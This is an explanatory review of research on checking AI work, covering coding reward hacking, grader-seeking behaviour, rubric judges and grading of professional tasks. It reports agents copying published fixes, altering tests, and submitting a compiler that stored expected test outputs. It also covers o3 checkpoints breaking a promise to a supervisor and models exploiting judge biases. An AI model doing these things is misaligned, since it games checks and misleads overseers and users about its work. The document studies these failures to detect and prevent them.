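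These ratings are rough. Tests look less robust in both Rajan's experiments and the Qwen team's own than the scheme suggests. Expert review isn't perfectly faithful either, since maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged. A proof checker with a correct, fixed specification comes close to having all three properties, but few tasks have such a specification.

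The paper's main conclusion is that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks as models improve. A fixed check can stop working because the model learns to game it, or because nearly every attempt passes and the advantages shrink to zero. The paper calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising for an imperfect objective, but its experiments can't show that it is inevitable.

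The team also tried to get around the shortage of experts by using feedback that people already give. It collected conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' messages as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were negative and 3.5% were positive, because people tend to move on to their next request when the work is good. Ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations produced a model that solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A method that also trained the model to avoid responses that drew complaints reached 59.8%. The benchmark is a set of tests, so the gain doesn't show that user feedback captures what tests miss.

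For whole projects written from scratch, the team had an agent inspect and grade the code. Early versions of the agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failing tests. With better instructions and the strongest of four models, the agent chose from up to four programs per task, and in 70.4% of tasks it picked the one that scored highest on a test suite.

### Shortcuts and their success rates

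To see how agents were passing its tests, the Qwen team had an automated reviewer read the records of training runs by one of its smaller models. The reviewer looked for seven kinds of behavior that could lead to a pass without a proper repair:

| Behavior | Share of runs | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Obtaining a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
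| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing the patch on how grading works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |

These behaviors are suspicious but not proven cheating. In the paper's example of altering tests, the agent created a new test file to reproduce a bug, which many programmers would consider good practice.

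Only the first two behaviors were associated with above-average success rates. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the low success rates of the other five behaviors as a sign that such measures work, and concludes that the remaining danger is agents actively looking for solutions.

The table can't quite establish that, because it pools easy and hard tasks. An agent may search the project's history mainly when it is stuck. If searching raised its success on hard tasks from 30% to 55%, the table would still show a below-average pass rate for that behavior. Yet training would reward it, because each attempt is scored only against other attempts at the same task. Pooling also affects the first row, since ready-made solutions may be easiest to find for tasks that are easy anyway. Comparing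 attempts within each task would be more informative.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes the same main problem of agents repeatedly obtaining published fixes while repairing code. The developers added training examples based on these cases, cleaned the environments, had a separate agent look for remaining leaks, and audited runs throughout training.

### The task filter and the monitor

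The Qwen team built two safeguards. The first filters out tasks with accidental faults, such as a description consisting only of the words "do-while loop". A model explores the project, reads the description and the tests, and judges whether the description is clear and the tests match it.

The team compared the filter with human labels. In the version with the most information, which included examples and the reference fix, people agreed with every "clear" label the filter gave, and it identified 83% of the clear tasks. It was less reliable at judging whether the tests match the description. People agreed with 76% of its positive verdicts, and it identified 87% of the tasks whose tests did match. These percentages are consistent with a small sample in which 41 of 54 positive verdicts were correct, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 85%. About a quarter of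 the tasks that pass this part of the filter may still have unsuitable tests.

Training on filtered tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and on a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so a developer who treats a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty will collect bad tasks.

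The second safeguard is a monitor that reads the full record of each run, including commands, network access and edited files. It checks each run against a list of known shortcuts and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another model reviews a sample of new runs, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

*The Verification Horizon* calls a pass "hacked" if the run triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't. Adding the two gives the ordinary test score. The figures for models trained without and with the monitor are:

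| Benchmark | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The monitored model has the lower test score on all three benchmarks, so anyone choosing by that score would pick the unmonitored model, which took shortcuts in over 40% of its successes. In the unmonitored run, the test score could stay high late in training while the clean score fell sharply.

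The paper's introduction attributes these changes to the filter and the monitor together, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The clean score also depends on both ability and method. When the unmonitored model took a shortcut on a task it could have solved without one, the task counted against it, so part of the 20-point gain may come from taking fewer shortcuts rather than from greater ability.

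A more serious weakness is that the same monitor was used in training and to produce the final count of hacked passes. A model can lower that count by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that aren't on the list, so the 0.56% covers only shortcuts the monitor recognises. Independent reviewers who don't know which model produced each run could check for others.

Training with tests doesn't always produce much hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on two models after ordinary training on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to hack. Both models then attempted two sets of problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that passing requires cheating. On the first set, both cheated less than before the training. On the second, one model cheated at a rate of 0.5% and the other at 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacks. How much hacking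 a model learns evidently depends a lot on how much its training tasks allow. The ordinary training did, however, raise both models' rates of lying on a separate test, from about 18% to 25% and 23%.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

An agent can also fit its work to the tests without further training, by running them and revising its code until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such work performs on tests the agent hasn't seen. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

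The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A held-out set checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group the rows of a table in another, while a held-out test does both at once. A reference program passes both sets, so the tasks are possible. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

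$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

A program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 points. The gap means little without the two pass rates, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Agents running in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode nearly always got almost perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

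Gaps were also larger on longer tasks. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), since programs of similar length can differ in how hard their parts are to fit together.

### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, and some of it clearly is. In one run, an agent assigned to write a C compiler submitted a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the fake compiler because it compared programs only by their visible scores.

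But an honest agent can produce a large gap too. Suppose it uses the visible tests to get every single feature working, and each connection between two features then has a 90% chance of being right. If a held-out test relies on five such connections, it passes with a probability of

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

which gives a gap of 41 points. For a weaker agent that gets only 80% of the connections right, the gap is 67 points. Longer programs have more connections, so their gaps would also tend to be larger. This simple model reproduces two of the main findings, larger gaps on long tasks and larger gaps for weaker models, without any gaming at all.

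The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this explanation for many cases. They found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, or the program missed unusual cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

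They also added tests of combined features to the visible tests, which should have helped if agents were only neglecting what nobody checked. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. This suggests that agents sometimes fail because they lack feedback and sometimes because they lack the ability.

An even clearer example is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different test suite and never optimised it for SpecBench's visible tests, so it can't have gamed them. It still scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled combinations of features well but often failed to reject invalid programs. The suite used to develop it had checked only valid ones.

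The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use a program, because the visible tests overstate the program's quality either way. It does matter for choosing a remedy. A monitor like the Qwen team's could catch an agent that stores the expected answers, but it wouldn't help an agent that can't make two features work together.

Running the same agents without access to the visible tests could help separate the two causes. If an agent then does better on the held-out tests, access to the visible ones had diverted it from real work, as happened in the run with the fake compiler.

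### Later checkpoints side with the grader

A model that pursues the user's goals and a model that pursues a high grade will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

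The researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents, which numbered in the thousands, said that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy tends to follow the grader's supposed preference, the model gives that preference more weight than the users'. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

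On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish:

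| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the biggest change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

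The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the released o3 also had safety training. Later checkpoints might be better at recalling the documents, although Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. A second experiment, more closely tied to tests, used two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the only reward. Both had learned to alter the tests. On short Python tasks, one model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for its original model, and the other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

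A model like this may do good work on a graded task because it expects a grade, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will work when nobody is checking. A monitor that lowers the reward is also part of the grading, so such a model might stop taking a shortcut only where it expects the monitor to detect it. A count of the monitor's alerts would not distinguish this from a model that had stopped taking the shortcut everywhere.

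## Training on rubrics scored by a model

Developers can score code by running tests, but they have no equivalent test for an answer to a patient's question about medicines or a student's question about a field of research. Many answers may be acceptable, and a good one has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe. Some developers therefore give each question its own rubric, have a model judge score answers against it, and use the scores as rewards in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this for medicine and science. Experts had written few rubrics in these fields, so language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer.

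### From marks to a reward

Suppose someone with a cold asks whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rubric might have three criteria:

- The answer says that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril (weight 5).
- It suggests paracetamol as an alternative (weight 3).
- It tells the user to take extra lisinopril (weight −2).

The third criterion describes something a good answer avoids, so its weight is negative. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, gave the reward as

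$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. An answer that explains the interaction, suggests no alternative and doesn't recommend extra lisinopril gets

$$R = \frac{5 + 0 + 2}{10} = 0.7.$$

"I don't know" gets 0.2 because it avoids the dangerous advice. If the judge mistakenly credits the first answer with suggesting paracetamol, that answer's reward rises to 1. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so this one mistake can put the first answer ahead of a better one.

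### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 scientific ones. In each field, they trained one copy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training.

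Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the majority of the panel:

| Share of all criteria | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: wrongly credited | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Medicine: wrongly refused | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Science: wrongly credited | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Science: wrongly refused | 4.4% | 2.4% |

These percentages make the judges look more reliable than they are, because the untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria. Out of 1,000 criteria, it would meet about 290. GPT-4o-mini would miss roughly 68 of those and wrongly credit 103 others, so 32% of its 325 credits would be wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 16%.

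### The exploitation rate

To see what the model was learning to get credit for, Mahmoud and colleagues graded its answers every 25 training steps. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

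If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and all three panel models reject credits totaling 26, the rate is 65%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. A judge that makes mistakes will produce a rate above zero even if the model being trained never learns to exploit them, so a rise during training is better evidence of exploitation than the rate itself. In medicine, the rate with GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 16%, the level expected from that judge's errors before training.

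Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the model's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score with GPT-4.1 applying the rubrics rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and ended at 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

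The late decline more likely came from the model learning which kinds of answer the judge overrates than from random errors. From the rough figures above, the weak judge accepted about 15% of unmet medical criteria and rejected about 23% of met ones, so *J* was about 0.62. By Rad and colleagues' formula, random errors of that size should only slow the improvement.

A developer who can't afford a panel needs another way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, that likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

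In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training therefore seems to teach the model more about what rubrics usually require than about medicine. The hidden tests in SWE-bench had a similar problem when they required a function name the agent couldn't have known.

### Three errors that earn credit

GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The ibuprofen question can illustrate each:

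- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires the answer to say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys. The answer mentions only blood pressure, and the judge gives full credit.
- **An unstated claim (34.6%).** The answer has to say that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril. It says only "it's best to avoid ibuprofen", and the judge infers the reason.
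- **A related topic (29.4%).** The answer has to warn that decongestants in cold remedies can raise blood pressure. It advises reading the labels of cold remedies because many contain paracetamol, and the judge accepts that as close enough.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. The first kind occurred even though the grading instructions required the judge to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by splitting compound criteria. The other two kinds depend more on how closely the judge reads, and they favor answers that touch on many topics over answers that make precise claims.

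### Higher scores for worse answers

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

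| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer is more likely to include something the rubric rewards, and the rubric seldom deducts points for a false or irrelevant sentence. An answer to the ibuprofen question could explain the interaction, suggest paracetamol, add a page of partly wrong advice about vitamins, and still score 1.

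An incomplete rubric resembles a test suite with low coverage, like the flipt suite that passed a cache which stored nothing. But training can make a gap in a rubric more harmful. The booking tests lack a nested pair, but they score the faulty line no higher than a correct one, so training doesn't favor it. The rubric, however, scores a padded answer higher than a concise one, so training against it makes answers less concise.

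The rubric-free comparison has weaknesses too. Nobody checked whether people share the panel's preference. The instructions also told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had produced. With more neutral instructions, the preference for the original model might have been smaller. The researchers also didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the emphasis on including things caused the decline.

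Rubric training can also produce improvements that people recognise. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a medical agent at Google DeepMind in simulated consultations. Their rubric covered diagnosis, treatment plans, communication, documentation and style, with penalties for serious safety errors. Clinicians who didn't know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. The agent started from a much stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the training differed in many other ways, so the penalties may not explain the better result.

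### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A rubric can also require a false claim. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if missing evidence meant zero probability. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that declined to give a number scored 36.

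Across 150 such questions, these attacks succeeded against 8–26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. The success rate also depends heavily on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics, changing only that model's configuration raised the rate from 33% to 76%.

Developers can look for such faults before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric but has a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For example, the first rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only for the name, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Editing by experts also seems to help. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on rubrics that physicians had edited did better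 than models trained on the unedited drafts.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) leaves the rubrics unchanged but ignores a random share of each question's criteria at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they are still comparable.

Suppose an answer is 4 points ahead of its group's average, and each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it disappears half the time, but if it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it disappears completely only one time in 16. The average lead is 2 points in both cases, but the reward is much less dependable for an answer that relies on a single trick. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

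They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to separate sets of questions. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Best score in training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
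| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best scores and mainly slowed the decline that followed. In science, the model trained on the full rubric scored 10 points higher at its peak than the dropout model did late in training. Stopping training at the right time would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but a developer needs a reliable signal to know when to stop.

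Most settings had only one training run, so the gain of about 2 points in medicine could be chance. When the researchers repeated one medical dropout run with a smaller model, the two late averages were 26.2 and 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be chance.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though these comparisons are subject to the same chance variation.

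### Judges with planted biases

It is hard to tell which of a judge's flaws a model is exploiting, because an ordinary judge may have many that nobody knows about. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, planted one known bias at a time. The reward was

$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

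where *b* is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. With the self-praise bonus, an answer worth 0.4 that praises itself gets 0.9 and beats a plain answer worth 0.6.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonuses for certain words and for blessings raised the score slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't rule out that a model is exploiting its judge.

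The model began exploiting the blessing bonus at step 68 on the medical questions, but didn't begin exploiting self-praise until step 460. It generally exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that, when a judge scores mathematical answers, the first flaw a model exploits can be predicted from how often the model produces the relevant answer and how often the judge accepts it.

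The planted bonus is half the range of the clean score, so these biases are probably much cruder than those of a real judge. The "clean" score also comes from a model, which has unknown biases of its own.

### How far the judges agree with people

The references in these experiments were all models, except for the clinicians in *ResidencyRL*. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but a model applied them.

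Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria experts passed and the ones they failed, with 100 for perfect agreement. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

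The strong training judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did. The panel may be wrong when the two disagree, so some of the credits counted as exploitation in the strong judge's runs may have been deserved. Agreement with experts matters most on answers from a model trained to score well with a judge, but nobody measured it there, because the experts had labelled answers by older GPT-4 models.

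Agreement varies widely across other studies. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge matched trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 criteria, all applied to one model's answers. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts and a judge gave the same rating 80.1% of the time across 12 cases.

Agreement percentages can be misleading when most criteria are met. Physicians marked 77% of the 6,853 HealthBench criteria in *MAM-AI* (2026) as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time. In that study, the share of criteria marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower for GPT-5 than for the physicians, and higher for the largest open models than for the physicians.

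There is less evidence that models choose between whole answers as people do, which the rubric-free comparison relies on. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared five judges with clinicians who hadn't been told which model wrote which answer. No judge matched every group of clinicians best, and GPT-5 always preferred its own answers.

Rubrics can miss overall quality even when people apply them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys assessed legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons favored the document intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores favored it only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce. However, some documents may not have matched the quality level the prompts were meant to produce.

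## Professional work with people as the reference

Much paid work produces a report, design or film to a client's brief. This work has no hidden tests, and two good versions may have little in common. Benchmark makers therefore give an agent a job that a professional has already done and ask people whether the agent's version is as good.

### Blind comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. The contributors had an average of 14 years' experience and based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the contributor's deliverable, which takes about seven hours to produce. People reviewed each task five times on average.

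For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders could sometimes guess which version came from a model, because Grok's output occasionally included its name.

A ranking shows which version lost but not how badly, so other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losses. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they judged it better than the professional's.

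### What agreement with people can show

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the model's version, 0 if it favors the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict *H* and an automated verdict *A* is

$$1 - |H - A|.$$

A grader that always declared a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with professionals, and professionals averaged 70.8% with each other.

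Like the maintainers who rejected patches their own projects had merged, these professionals are a noisy reference standard. A simple model gives an idea of how much the noise matters. Suppose one version is always better, nobody declares a tie, and each professional independently picks the better version with probability *q*. Then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.708,$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. Even a perfect grader would agree with a professional only 82% of the time. The automated grader would be right about 74% of the time, and in roughly four out of ten of its disagreements with a professional, the professional would be wrong. The agreement rate doesn't show which four.

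A grader better than the professionals could therefore exceed 71% agreement with them. But the professionals' errors probably aren't independent. If many of them overrate attractive formatting, they will agree with each other more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and a grader can raise its agreement with them by making the same mistake.

Agreement was highest on work from weaker models, which is easier to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader did worse on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

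### Ratings from model judges

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the 220 tasks, called GDPval-AA, with model judges. The first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare two models' work. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the professionals' work at about 1000 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5. On this scale, the expected share of wins for a model that leads by *D* points is

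$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

so a lead of 861 points implies that the judges would prefer the model's work to the professional's more than 99% of the time.

There are reasons to doubt such a lopsided result. The rating measures what model judges prefer, and it depends on matches between models, so the lead over professionals is largely an extrapolation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in which none of six models met the organisation's standard for employees. That test used different tasks and a different standard, so both results could be correct.

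The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses a panel of judges and anchors its scale by setting the score of another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Its scores measure how a model compares with other models, not with a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 240 freelance projects, most of them bought from people who had already done the work for pay. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, games and videos. Their median price is $200, and their median working time is 11.5 hours.

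Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version does. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which version is the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also thought automated graders couldn't yet evaluate deliverables, because that requires opening many kinds of files in the right software and examining them at length.

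The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they failed almost every project. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that they could recognize good work. Two further checks are more helpful. The researchers audited every verdict in an agent's favor, and two of them regraded 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected, which puts the rate of such errors below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But the best agent scored 2.5%, so even an error rate well below that limit could mean the evaluators missed half of its successes.

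Evaluators also compared pairs of agents, choosing one or calling them equal. On this harder question they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They preferred opposite agents only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main question to fall as agents improve and their mistakes become harder to spot.

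### A judge calibrated on older agents

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports a direct comparison between people and a model judge on these projects. The judge was itself an agent that opened both versions in real applications. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about as much work from four earlier agents as people had, then tried it on two newer ones:

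| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

As the judge, GPT-5.5 accepted 43 of the 240 projects, while people accepted 15. At least 28 of GPT-5.5's acceptances were therefore wrong by the human standard. The judge still ranked the agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

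In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to this kind of failure, since model judges struggle with professional software just as the agents do.

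A second possible cause is that, in the newer runs, a separate critic model reviewed each deliverable, and the agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Work that one model has accepted may be more likely to be accepted by another, even if a client would still reject it.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. When the index launched just over a year earlier, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%.

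Anthropic's results table doesn't name the graders and refers readers to the model's system card for the method. The Center for AI Safety says its partner Scale Labs runs the manual evaluations for the index, so people at Scale Labs probably graded these projects too. Who graded them matters a lot, because the model judge more than doubled the scores of the two newer agents it graded.

If people did the grading, their agreement rate would now be much more informative than the original 94.4%, because two evaluators who each passed a random 41% of projects would agree only about 52% of the time.

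### Faults that a program can find

A program can check parts of even very open-ended work:

| Work | A program can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-second advertisement with a supplied voice-over | The file plays, lasts about 60 seconds and contains the recording | Whether the animation looks professional and suits the words |
| A floor plan from a client's measurements | The file opens and the dimensions match | Whether the furniture layout is practical |
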